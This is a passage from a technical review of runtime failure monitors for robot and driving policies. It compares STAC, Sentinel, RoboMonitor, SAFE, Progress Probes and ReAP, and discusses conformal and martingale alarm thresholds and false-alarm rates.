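An AUROC of 0.958 is not a reliable forecast of performance on a working robot. The main comparison uses only the four faults that met the study's requirements in all six environments: sensor noise, sensor dropout, an abrupt shift in the readings and a stuck actuator. It excludes two of the hardest faults in the July benchmark, delayed observations and altered motion for one particular action. Delayed observations could be tested in LunarLander and Breakout, where ACTI's AUROC was only about 0.68.

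Three of the four faults were introduced by editing recorded data, so the policy never reacted to the corrupted readings. Only the stuck actuator was tested in closed loop, where the fault changes the situations the policy encounters next. At the thresholds used, about 5% of normal steps raise an alarm. That is about 50 alarms in a normal episode of 1,000 steps, far too many for a machine that stops at each one.

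### What drift means for older results

When Mittag and colleagues repeated the test with imaginary faults in clean episodes, eight of the fifteen monitors, including PEDM and ACTI itself, falsely detected anomalies. In an early trial with one policy and the usual before-and-after comparison, including the action appeared to raise AUROC by 0.09, but the gain in the full study was 0.010.

Published AUROC figures based on before-and-after comparisons are therefore unreliable until someone repeats the tests with clean twins. Most are probably too high, but the size of the error depends on the monitor and the task, so the ranking of methods may change too. Some older results look more reliable. DEXTER did not respond to the imaginary faults, which suggests that its advantage on correlated noise was not due only to drift. Prashant and colleagues avoided the before-and-after comparison by taking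 their false alarms from separate, unaltered episodes.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small simulated tasks with faults that begin abruptly at a known time. Gardille and Ahmad (2023), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, came closer to road conditions by testing a transition monitor in the driving simulator CARLA, but they describe the evaluation as preliminary. Whether detection makes these policies safer is a separate question, which Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) took up in *Can you trust your Agent?*

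Calibration by time step may also be hard to transfer to vehicles. It works in a simulator because every episode starts similarly, so step 300 usually falls in a similar phase of the task. But three hundred steps into a journey, one car may be parking and another joining a motorway. A monitor for cars would probably need to compare each score with normal scores from similar situations, such as the same speed and type of road. The November study did not test this approach.

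## Predicting failure in generative robot policies

The reinforcement-learning policies in the November 2026 comparison nearly always chose the same action in the same state. Many newer robot policies vary their actions because they are generative, meaning they sample their next movements from a learned probability distribution. Most of these policies learn by imitating recordings of people operating the robot.

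Two common designs for generative robot policies are diffusion policies and vision-language-action models. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and removes noise step by step until a sequence of movements remains. Some vision-language-action models, such as OpenVLA, output actions piece by piece, as a chatbot outputs words. Others, such as π0 and π0.5, turn noise into movements by a method related to diffusion.

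Most generative policies plan several steps at once. At time t the policy samples a chunk of h actions,

aₜ = (aₜ|ₜ, aₜ₊₁|ₜ, …, aₜ₊ₕ₋₁|ₜ),

where aₜ₊ᵢ|ₜ is the action planned at time t for time t + i. The robot carries out the first k actions and then samples a new chunk. With h = 16 and k = 8, each new chunk covers eight steps that the old chunk had already planned.

### Why disagreement misleads

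Suppose a cup stands between a robot's hand and its target, and half the people in the training recordings reached around it on the left and half on the right. A well-trained policy will sample plans that pass 10 cm to either side. The samples have a standard deviation of about 10 cm, and all of them are safe, although their average goes through the cup. A monitor that treats spread as uncertainty, as ensemble monitors do, would raise a false alarm here and would miss a failure in which every sample put the object down in the same wrong place.

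*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) found that the variance of a generative policy's outputs revealed only 26% of failures in a simulated task where two mobile robots close a box.

### Comparing successive plans

Their own monitor, Sentinel, has a fast part and a slow part. The fast part, STAC, compares the old chunk with the new one over the steps that both cover. It samples many chunks each time and compares the two sets as distributions, so two equally good routes do not count as a contradiction. One distance it can use is the maximum mean discrepancy:

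MMD² = E[κ(x, x′)] + E[κ(y, y′)] − 2E[κ(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are samples from the old plan, y and y′ are samples from the new one, and κ is close to 1 for similar movements and close to 0 for different ones. If κ is exactly 1 for two routes on the same side of the cup and 0 otherwise, the distances are:

| Old samples | New samples | MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0 |
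| Half left, half right | All left | 0.5 |
| All left | All left | 0 |
| All left | All right | 2 |

STAC adds up these distances over the run and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. A policy that wavers once and then stays left adds 0.5 to the total, while one that keeps changing sides adds 2 with each change. Agia's team set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs. With conformal calibration, such a threshold can bound false alarms.

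The second row of the table shows a weakness of STAC. Its score rises when the policy chooses a side, even though that is normal behavior. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection.

### Asking a vision-language model about progress

STAC cannot detect failures in which the policy acts consistently, for example by stalling or by carrying an object to the wrong place. To catch these failures, Sentinel's slow part sends the video so far to GPT-4o, a general vision-language model, along with the elapsed time, the time limit and a description of the task. The model reasons in words and answers "ok" or "failure". This check needs no training runs and no access to the policy, but an answer took 14 seconds on average.

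The table shows results from two tests. In the box-closing task, the boxes were of unfamiliar sizes and the policy succeeded 41% of the time. In the other test, a real mobile robot pushed a chair, with ten successful and ten failed runs. Detection time is the average time from the start of a failed run to the alarm.

| Monitor | Simulation: failures caught | False alarms | Detection time | Real robot: failures caught | False alarms | Detection time |
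|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output variance | 28% | 0% | 17.3 s | 60% | 10% | 10.7 s |
| STAC | 99% | 7% | 14.7 s | 80% | 10% | 9.8 s |
| GPT-4o on video | 69% | 5% | 21.0 s | 90% | 0% | 12.9 s |
| Sentinel (both parts) | 100% | 10% | 14.3 s | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |

Most failures in this simulated test were erratic, the kind STAC is suited to detecting. When Agia and colleagues chose conditions that mainly made the policy stall or drift, STAC caught 44% of failures. The combination caught 93%, with a false alarm rate 7 percentage points higher. When GPT-4o received a single image instead of the video, it classified every run as a failure.

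The box test also shows why unfamiliarity is a poor predictor of failure. Monitors that compared the robot's images with those from successful runs flagged every run in which the robot succeeded with an unfamiliar box.

On the real robot, GPT-4o's average detection time is shorter than its average response time. The detection time therefore seems to mark when the video had shown enough evidence, and a live alarm would come later. Agia and colleagues state that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and does not aim to predict them.

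A smaller model trained for monitoring can respond much faster. In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) adapted a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model in two stages. They first trained it on 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings to predict what the cameras would show after given commands. They then trained it on up to 100 episodes in which people had marked the task phase, any failure and the moment of completion. In operation, the model needs only the camera images and the instruction. It responds in about 0.2 seconds because it outputs scores instead of written reasoning.

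Unusually, RoboMonitor's alarms changed what the robot did. A planner used them to start prepared recovery routines in 40 simulated tool-sorting trials and 40 reel-packing trials with two real arms.

| Result | Simulated sorting | Real packing |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that occurred | 12 | 18 |
| Failures detected | 11 | 15 |
| Successful recoveries | 11 | 13 |
| False recovery triggers | 0 | 0 |
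| Trials completed | 39 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

Recovery raised the real robot's completions from 22 to 35, assuming each failure would otherwise have ended its trial. There was no comparison group. The monitor had no false triggers in 40 trials, but the true rate could still be as high as about 7% of trials. Both tasks were in the labelled training data, so the trials did not test performance on new tasks. With only 52 labelled episodes, the monitor recognised phases well but failures poorly, with an average precision of 46%, while a rival model trained on the same labels reached 59%. With 100 episodes, RoboMonitor reached 72% and the rival 68%.

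### Reading the policy's internal values

A vision-language-action model computes thousands of internal values for every chunk of actions, and a monitor can use them with almost no extra computation. The best-known example is *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the road-obstacle paper with nearly the same name. Gu, Ju and colleagues found that these values separate success from failure in a similar way across tasks. They trained a small network on successful and failed runs to turn the values into one failure score, then tested it on tasks absent from its training.

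Failure monitors are difficult to train because engineers usually know only whether a whole run failed. A robot may grasp a carrot perfectly and then miss the bowl. A monitor trained to label every moment of that run as a failure also learns to label good grasps as failures.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, train the score differently. For each pair of a failed run f and a successful run s, the loss is

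max(0, m − maxₜ score(f, t) + maxₜ score(s, t)).

The first loss pushes the highest score in the failed run above the highest score in the successful one by a margin m, without specifying when the failure happened. A second loss finds the sharpest rise in the failed run's score and pushes the average after it above the average before it. Replacing these losses with one that gives every moment in a run the same label lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points.

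The measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raise no alarm, so random guessing would score 50%. The monitor was not trained on the new tasks.

| Policy and test | Hide-and-Seek, known tasks | Hide-and-Seek, new tasks | SAFE, known tasks | SAFE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 85% | 83% | 82% | 78% |
| π0, simulation | 89% | 89% | 87% | 80% |
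| π0.5, simulation | 86% | 71% | 79% | 64% |
| π0.5, real arm, cubes | 97% | 91% | 99% | 80% |
| π0.5, real arm, kitchen | 97% | 97% | 78% | 88% |

On average, the gain is larger on new tasks than on known ones, and new tasks matter most for a general-purpose robot. But Park and colleagues averaged these results over thresholds meant to allow false alarms in 15%, 20% and 25% of successful runs. A factory would probably want far fewer false alarms, and the results do not show how many failures the monitor would catch at that lower rate.

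Failed runs are expensive to collect on real robots, since some of them break things. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, use only successes. They label each moment t of a successful run of length T with the fraction of the run still to come, 1 − t/T, and fit a linear function of the internal values z to predict it:

ζ̂ = wᵀz + b.

In operation, the score is the difference between this estimate and the fraction that should remain if the run takes the average successful time μ:

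s = ζ̂ − (1 − t/μ).

If a task normally takes 20 seconds, a quarter of it should remain after 15. If the robot has dropped the object, the estimated fraction remaining may still be 0.70. The score is the difference between 0.70 and the expected 0.25, or 0.45. Calculating the score takes 0.026 milliseconds.

On six simulated tasks with π0.5, the probe had an AUROC of 0.91 for whole runs and 0.90 on new tasks. SAFE, which was also trained on failures, had 0.93 and 0.90. However, the alarms came late. With the threshold set to give 5% false alarms, the probe had caught 19% of failures halfway through the episode and 64% by the end. One version of SAFE had caught 37% and 72% at the same points.

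The AUROC is hard to interpret because the score includes elapsed time. A successful run ends when the task is done, while a failed one presumably continues to the time limit, so its score has longer to rise. A plain timer would also separate many of these runs, and Bhardwaj and colleagues do not compare their probe with one. Time probably does not explain the whole result, because a probe on a different model's internal values, with the same time term, had an AUROC of only 0.61. STAC's score is open to a similar doubt because it is a running total. The matched-time tests that Mittag and colleagues used for reinforcement learning would be harder to run here, since a successful run has no late steps to compare.

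### Novelty scores from successful runs

Other monitors learn what successful runs look like and treat departures from them as warnings. FAIL-Detect (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) estimates how probable the current observation is under a model fitted to successful runs.

FIPER, the method of Römer and colleagues, combines two scores. For novelty, it passes the policy's internal summary φ of the observation through a fixed network g with random weights, and through a second network p that has learned to copy g on familiar data. The score is

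‖p(φ) − g(φ)‖².

The copy is accurate where p had training examples and poor elsewhere, so its error indicates how unfamiliar an input is. FIPER combines this score over a sliding window because current policies can often handle brief unfamiliarity. Its other score, the entropy of sampled action chunks, is designed to allow for situations in which several actions are right.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested all these monitors on the same runs, in simulation and on a Franka arm that stacked blocks, poured coffee beans and did four other tasks. The figures are AUROCs for telling failed moments from normal ones. Those for known tasks on the real arm are unweighted averages across the six tasks.

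| Monitor | Trained on failures | Simulation, known tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real arm, known tasks | Real arm, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probe | No | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| SAFE (simple network) | Yes | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| FAIL-Detect on internal values | No | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| FIPER, novelty | No | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| FIPER, entropy | No | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
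| STAC | No | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

In simulation, the novelty scores become almost no better than chance at predicting failure when the task is new. This is expected, because a new task looks novel even when the robot performs it well. The entropy score does not depend on whether the task is familiar, and it still predicts failure on new tasks.

The results on the real arm are less clear. The paper reports averages of 0.78 for the Progress Probe and 0.69 for FAIL-Detect on known tasks, which would put the probe ahead, but its task-by-task figures average 0.72 for the probe and 0.76 for FAIL-Detect. The probe also scores 0.26 on pouring beans when that task was in its training data and 0.84 when it was not, so at least one number is suspect. With only 20 runs per task, small differences mean little.

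STAC's poor results are the most surprising, because it had succeeded with the box and the chair. It also did poorly in two other comparisons from 2026, with balanced accuracies between 49% and 72%. These studies used large vision-language-action models, whereas Agia and colleagues used diffusion policies trained for one task each. The larger models may fail more consistently, and STAC cannot detect consistent failures. Researchers testing a rival method may also have tuned STAC less carefully than its developers did.

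### Predicting the consequences of an action

All these monitors evaluate only the current situation, but a robot's hand may be in a good position just before it knocks over a stack of plates. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that estimates what a chunk of actions will lead to before the robot executes it.

One approach starts by training a detector on images from successful and failed runs. The detector compresses each image into a short vector z, and its final layer turns z into a risk between 0 and 1. The target risk is 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed one. The second step is to freeze the detector and train another network to predict, from the current image and the proposed actions, what z will be H steps later. The frozen final layer turns this prediction into a future risk. The monitor raises an alarm if either the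 present or the future risk crosses its threshold.

ReAP needs failed runs and the proposed actions, but not the policy's internal values. On one graphics card, the detector took about 10 milliseconds, and the prediction added 14 milliseconds to the policy's 67.

Across four simulated combinations of policy and tasks, ReAP's balanced accuracy averaged 80%, and its average alarm came 41% of the way through a failed run, counting missed failures as 100%. Because a random alarm raised before anything has gone wrong also counts as early, Liu and colleagues use a main score that accounts for false alarms as well. It averages the share of successful runs with no alarm and the mean share of a failed run remaining at the alarm, counting missed failures as zero. A monitor that always raises an alarm at the start scores 0.5, as does one that never raises an alarm. ReAP averaged 0.71 and had the highest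 score in all four settings, although FIPER had higher balanced accuracy in three.

With π0.5 on a real robot, the monitor's balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes. SAFE scored higher on the main metric for cloth folding, 0.62 against 0.60. The team trained a monitor on runs of each task, so these results cover only known tasks. Alarms were recorded but did not affect the robot.

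Adding the prediction to the detector raised the main score by 1 to 3 points in simulation, a smaller gain than one would expect from the design. The prediction does use the actions, since its score fell from 0.68 to 0.62 when Liu and colleagues swapped in an action chunk from another run of the same task. But much of what makes a chunk risky seems to be visible in the scene already.

The monitors' requirements differ widely. Each delay below is the time a monitor adds to the policy's own computing time, and the delays were measured on different hardware.

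| Monitor | Data needed besides the policy's own | Access to the policy | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | Successful runs, for the threshold | Many sampled chunks | About 160 ms |
| GPT-4o on video | None | None | 14 s |
| RoboMonitor | 25 hours of recordings and 52 to 100 labelled episodes | None | About 200 ms |
| SAFE | Successful and failed runs | Internal values | Under 1 ms |
| Hide-and-Seek | Successful and failed runs | Internal values | 1 ms |
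| Progress Probe | Successful runs | Internal values | Under 0.1 ms |
| FAIL-Detect | Successful runs | Internal values or none | 0.2 to 10 ms |
| FIPER | Successful runs | Internal values and sampled chunks | About 160 ms |
| ReAP | Successful and failed runs | Proposed actions | 10 to 14 ms |

Agia and colleagues describe STAC's computational overhead as negligible because a graphics card can sample the chunks in parallel. The 160-millisecond figure comes from Liu and colleagues, who ran STAC with the much larger π0.5 model.

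### Familiar objects in an unfamiliar situation

A lorry carrying traffic lights to a building site has confused real driving systems. The perception network correctly recognises the lorry and the lights, neither of which is unusual, but the system mistakenly treats the lights as signals. A picture of a stop sign on a billboard poses the same problem. Researchers call these cases semantic anomalies because the anomaly lies in the meaning of the scene. Nasvytis and colleagues used the same term for changed dynamics.

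A monitor that checks each object separately will miss such a scene. A language model has general knowledge about lorries and traffic lights, but it may need many seconds to apply it. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a fast model and a slow one, with a planner that gives the slow one time to finish.

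The fast check starts with an object detector that describes the scene in words, such as "traffic light on a truck". A small language model converts the description into a vector e, called an embedding, in which similar meanings lie close together. The monitor compares e with the stored vectors eᵢ from normal operation:

s(e) = −maxᵢ (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. If nearly all normal scenes have a stored neighbour with a cosine above 0.90, the threshold is −0.90. A scene whose closest neighbour has a cosine of 0.80 scores −0.80, which is above the threshold and triggers an alarm. In most of their tests, the researchers averaged over the five closest neighbours.

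The alarm starts the slow check. A large language model receives the description and the list of available responses, then either selects a response or lets the robot continue, so that the robot can carry on when an anomaly is harmless.

Meanwhile the robot keeps moving. A drone that flies on at full speed for three seconds may no longer be able to reach its alternative landing site. The planner therefore computes one normal trajectory and a recovery trajectory to each safe region, under two constraints on the commands u:

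- The next command is the same in all trajectories, uⁱₜ = u⁰ₜ, so the drone always keeps at least one way out.
- The recovery trajectories are identical for the first K steps, where K is the longest time the slow model may take.

After an alarm, the drone follows the shared part of the recovery trajectories, which usually means slowing down, so it can still reach every option on the list when the slow model's answer arrives. Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach, within a fixed time, the region the model chooses. The proof does not cover whether that region is a good choice, and it assumes that the answer arrives within K steps and that the drone moves as the planner predicts.

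In 500 simulated flights, the drone reached the chosen region every time. A planner that kept recovery options but ignored the delay reached it in 23% of flights, and one that began planning only once the danger was evident reached it in 15%. These simulations assumed that the language model would answer within 1.5 seconds. On the team's own hardware, GPT-4 with written reasoning took 19 seconds on average, and a smaller GPT model took 3.1 seconds. At its average simulated speed of 2.5 m/s, the drone would fly 47 m in 19 seconds. The real drone used the smaller model, and one of its two recovery options was to hover in a holding zone, an option that a car on a motorway does not have. It handled all three types of scenario shown: a clear landing site, a site blocked by another drone, and a harmless keyboard on the ground.

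The team tested the fast check on simulated driving scenes modelled on documented failures, including the lorry with traffic lights.

| Monitor | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance in the object detector | 40% | 13% |
| GPT-4 on a text description, short answer | 74% | 19% |
| GPT-4V on the image, with written reasoning | 89% | 10% |
| Embedding from a 7-billion-parameter model | 95% | 5% |
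| Embedding from a 110-million-parameter model | 69% | 5% |
| Image embedding, familiar routes | 86% | 5% |
| Image embedding, new routes | 99% | 57% |

A fast comparison with past experience did better than a large model reasoning from scratch. But the two text embeddings received perfect object lists from the simulator, while a real car would depend on its detector. The image embedding doesn't need an object list, but it flagged new scenery as dangerous as soon as the route changed. Even 5% is a high rate for a check that runs ten times a second, because it would start the slow model every two seconds on average if the frames were independent.

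The slow check was reasonably accurate on written scenarios for an air taxi. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, it called for a response to 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. Without the reasoning, it caught only 65% of the dangerous ones.

Sentinel, published three months later by several of the same researchers, applies the same division of labour to a policy's behaviour. The slower model's judgements have since become faster. Park and colleagues measured 2.3 seconds per judgement for an open vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, and Ajith and colleagues reduced the time to 0.2 seconds. A general model still detects failures poorly without special training. Given only a few examples, Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, had an average precision of 33%, compared with 72% for RoboMonitor. Both of these later tests involved robot arms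 and similar machines handling objects, where a failure is usually visible in the scene. Neither covered roads on which every object is behaving normally.

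## Setting the alarm threshold

Engineers usually have many recordings of normal operation and few of failures, so most methods set the alarm threshold by measuring how high a monitor's score gets when nothing is wrong.

### Fitting a curve to normal scores

The parametric method assumes that normal scores follow a known type of distribution. For SelfOracle, the autoencoder monitor, Stocco and colleagues treat each pixel's reconstruction error as roughly normal, with its own variance. The sum of the squared errors then approximately follows a Gamma distribution, with density

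f(x) = bᵃ xᵃ⁻¹ e⁻ᵇˣ / Γ(a),

where a sets the curve's shape, b sets its scale, and Γ(a) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Stocco and colleagues choose the a and b that make the recorded errors most likely. If F(x) is the probability of a normal score up to x, the threshold for a tail probability α is

θ = F⁻¹(1 − α).

One fit gave a = 15 and b = 392, so the average normal score was 0.038. A tail probability of 5% puts the threshold at 0.056, and 1% puts it at 0.065. These are the results for the same type of autoencoder, as shares of three-second windows of driving:

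| Tail probability | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, changed weather or light | Failures predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 77% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 56% |

In normal conditions, the first setting gives a false alarm about once a minute and the second about once every 25 minutes. SelfOracle's headline result, 77% of failures predicted with 1% false alarms, appears to combine results from the two settings.

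The 1% setting does not suit every monitor. It caught no failures with another autoencoder that Stocco and colleagues tried. *DeepGuard* (2021), which describes a similar monitor, also reports that 1% made the predictor useless and that 5% worked better. Stricter settings depend heavily on the fitted curve. A tail probability of 1 in 10,000 puts SelfOracle's threshold at 0.086, but 10,000 normal frames would contain only about one score that high, so there is very little data for checking the curve at that threshold.

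### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses ranks and needs no curve. Engineers record n normal runs that the monitor did not train on and note the highest score in each. They sort these maximum scores and set the threshold at the one with rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th-smallest maximum.

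If the next run is also normal and is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 runs is equally likely, its maximum score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if its rank is 96 or higher, which has a probability of 5%. The chance of a false alarm at any point in the run is therefore at most 5%, whatever distribution the scores follow. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer et al.) gives a full proof.

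The method uses one number per run because successive frames resemble each other and so are not exchangeable. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives the same reason for calibrating on whole runs. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) also calibrate on whole runs, for two-armed robots that handle cables in data centres. They smooth the scores within each run before taking the maximum.

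The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have collected. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that the rate for a particular set varies around this average and that more data narrows the spread. If the runs are independent, calibrating on 99 of them gives an actual false-alarm rate between about 2% and 9% nine times out of ten. With 999 runs, the range is about 4% to 6%.

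The number of calibration runs also limits how low a false-alarm rate the threshold can guarantee. With n runs, the lowest is 1/(n + 1), so a 5% bound needs at least 19 runs. Römer and colleagues had ten runs for each of their real-robot tasks, too few to guarantee a rate below 9%.

Conformal calibration does not limit how many failures a monitor misses. A monitor that outputs random numbers would meet the same 5% bound on false alarms, but it would catch only about 5% of failures if failed runs last as long as normal ones. Even with a useful score, the threshold may be too high to give early warning. When Römer and colleagues compared thresholds, the conformal ones raised few false alarms, but they caught fewer failures, and caught them later, than a simpler threshold set separately for each time step, which has no false-alarm bound for the whole run. They conclude that conformal thresholds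 are better suited to detecting failures than to predicting them.

### Bounding missed failures instead

Engineers who have recordings of dangerous situations can calibrate the threshold on them. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) rank a new situation's predicted safety score among the scores of known unsafe situations, and warn the driver unless the new situation looks safer than nearly all of them. This bounds the share of unsafe situations that get no warning. Prashant and colleagues claimed a guarantee of detection, which would have required anomalous data of this kind.

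About 30 unsafe examples are enough to bound the chance of missing an unsafe situation at 5%. Verifying a fixed threshold's miss rate with 95% confidence would take about 600 examples by the standard inequality that Luo and colleagues use for comparison. The guarantee from 30 examples is weaker because it limits the chance of missing each unsafe situation but doesn't rule out clusters of misses. Luo and colleagues argue that such clusters matter little to one driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but matter more to a company with a large fleet. On two real driving datasets, they found that misses were not strongly correlated.

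With too few unsafe examples, the monitor has to warn almost constantly. Luo and colleagues prove that a warning rule based only on ranks, with n unsafe examples and a permitted miss rate α, must have a false-positive rate of at least 1 − (n + 1)α. With nine unsafe examples and a permitted miss rate of 5%, the rule raises false alarms in at least half of safe situations. In their driving tests, which mostly used about 50 unsafe examples, the false-positive rate was often below 1%.

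### A new city or season

Suppose engineers calibrate a car's monitor in summer, when the maximum scores of normal trips average 10 with a standard deviation of 2. If the maxima are normally distributed, the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate is about 13.3. In autumn, low sun and wet leaves raise the average to 12. The car drives as well as before, but about 26% of its trips now set off a false alarm. The proof fails because an autumn trip is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the summer ones.

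Scores can also fall. In a city with plainer streets, normal trips might average 8, and false alarms would almost disappear. But scores during failures may fall too, in which case the monitor would miss more failures, with no visible sign that its threshold is wrong.

SelfOracle's false alarms show the first effect, rising from 0.2% to 5.2% of windows when the weather or light changed. Ward and colleagues also list hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in how operators behave as causes. For general-purpose robots, a new task is enough of a change to be a cause. Park and colleagues' false-alarm guarantee does not cover their tests on new tasks because, as they note, it assumes exchangeable runs, and unseen tasks are not available at calibration.

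The direct remedy is to recalibrate the threshold, or to keep a separate one for each city and season. Each threshold needs its own set of normal runs, with at least 19 to bound the false-alarm rate at 5%.

A moving window automates this by calculating the threshold from the most recent runs only. It adapts to gradual changes, including faults. If a lens slowly clouds over, the window fills with cloudy images and the monitor treats them as normal. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends a separate detector for changes in operating conditions. When it detects a change, the system suspends anomaly decisions and retrains the monitor on the new conditions. A vehicle would need some other protection in the meantime. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a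 test in which the drift detectors took about ten minutes to agree that a software update had changed the data, enough time for a car at 30 m/s to travel 18 km.

Adaptive conformal methods adjust the threshold after every observation. In the usual form,

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η(eₜ − α),

where eₜ is 1 if the last score exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. With α = 0.05, one exceedance raises the threshold by as much as 19 ordinary scores lower it, so the long-run rate settles near 1 in 20 even if conditions change. *CoCoNav* (2026) uses updates of this kind to set safety margins for a robot moving through crowds. The robot predicts where people will walk, sees where they went, and widens or narrows its margins accordingly.

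The method works better for prediction errors than for alarms. If engineers apply it directly to an anomaly score, it holds the alarm rate near 5% whether the machine is working perfectly or failing all the time. To control false alarms, the system would need feedback after each alarm on whether anything had been wrong.

### Accumulating evidence

A sequential test, such as the cumulative sum used in DEXTER+C, combines many scores before it raises an alarm. Martingale tests work similarly but also bound false alarms over the whole time they run.

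The test first converts each score into a p-value, the share of calibration scores that are at least as high. If new scores are exchangeable with the calibration scores, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test then behaves like a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that the p-values will be small. After t observations, the gambler's capital is

Mₜ = ∏ ε pᵢ^(ε−1),

where ∏ means multiplying the factors for all the observations and ε, between 0 and 1, sets how aggressively the gambler bets. With ε = 0.5, each factor is 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 1 halves it. The average factor is exactly 1 when the p-values are evenly spread, so the gambler cannot expect to profit from normal data.

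By Ville's inequality, the chance that such capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 0.05, the alarm level is 20, and two p-values of 0.01 at the start raise the capital to 25. The monitor can check after every frame without raising the total chance of a false alarm above 5%. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies this rule to safety monitors for control systems, and *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) applies it to object trackers.

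Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain that successive camera frames are correlated, which violates the exchangeability assumption, so the capital can keep growing even in normal driving. One of their monitors therefore uses only the latest frames, assuming that frames within a short window are nearly exchangeable. This makes the test usable, but Ville's bound no longer applies.

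The test used emergency braking in the CARLA simulator, at 20 frames a second. Rain stayed within the training range in 108 episodes and exceeded it in 92, and the monitor detected all 92. The detection delay is measured from the moment the rain left the training range. The thresholds apply to the logarithm of the capital.

| Frames in window | Threshold | False alarms | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
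| 5 | 8 | 2 of 108 | 0.76 s |
| 5 | 9 | 1 of 108 | 1.04 s |
| 10 | 12 | 1 of 108 | 0.72 s |
| 10 | 14 | 0 of 108 | 0.89 s |
| 20 | 16 | 1 of 108 | 0.60 s |
| 20 | 17 | 0 of 108 | 0.66 s |

For each window length, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. One episode that Cai and Koutsoukos describe lasted seven seconds. If that is typical, the 108 normal episodes add up to about 13 minutes of driving, and a monitor with no false alarms in that time could still average several an hour.

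Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested the bound on much longer streams. They used a martingale to monitor a filter that corrected forecasts of quantities such as electricity use and road traffic. With α = 0.05, at most about 7 of 135 runs on uncorrupted data should have raised an alarm, but all 135 did. On artificial exchangeable scores, the same program raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. Detectors based on cumulative sums also raised alarms in all 135 runs on the uncorrupted data.

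These systems were not robots, and their forecasts overlapped heavily from one step to the next. But successive camera frames overlap too, and another of Han and Qu's tests is relevant to any machine that reacts to its own monitor. They ran the complete system on artificial data without drift, and it raised alarms in all 60 runs. The system's own scores violated the assumption, although the test does not show which part of the system was responsible. A car that slows down after an alarm changes the images its camera records, which also affects its monitor's later scores. Engineers therefore need to count alarms on long normal drives with the whole system running, whatever the method's theoretical bound.

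### Why most alarms can be false

Even a small false-alarm rate per frame can produce several false alarms an hour. At 10 frames a second, a monitor scores 36,000 frames an hour. If each normal frame has a 0.0001 chance of crossing the threshold and the frames are independent, the monitor raises 3.6 false alarms an hour on average.

Even a much better monitor can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose a real hazard occurs once in 1,000 hours, the monitor catches 95% of hazards, and it raises a false alarm every 10 hours. In 1,000 hours, it raises 0.95 real alarms and 100 false ones on average, so the share of alarms that are real is

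0.95 / (0.95 + 100) ≈ 0.9%.

Half the alarms would be real only if false alarms occurred about once every 1,050 hours. If frames are independent, that is one false alarm in 38 million frames.

Correlation between frames can reduce the number of separate alarms. If a score that crosses the threshold stays above it for five seconds, the 3.6 bad frames an hour come in bursts of 50, or one burst every 14 hours. But correlation also makes it less useful to wait for several high scores in a row. Suppose 1% of normal frames cross the threshold and the monitor waits for three in a row. Independent frames would meet this condition at one frame in a million, but if a high score has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the rate rises to 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about one frame in 120.

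Correlated false alarms also cluster by place and time. A bridge that casts an odd shadow may trigger a false alarm in every car that passes, so the average rate over all driving doesn't show how often the alarm sounds on a particular route.

### Smoothing and delay

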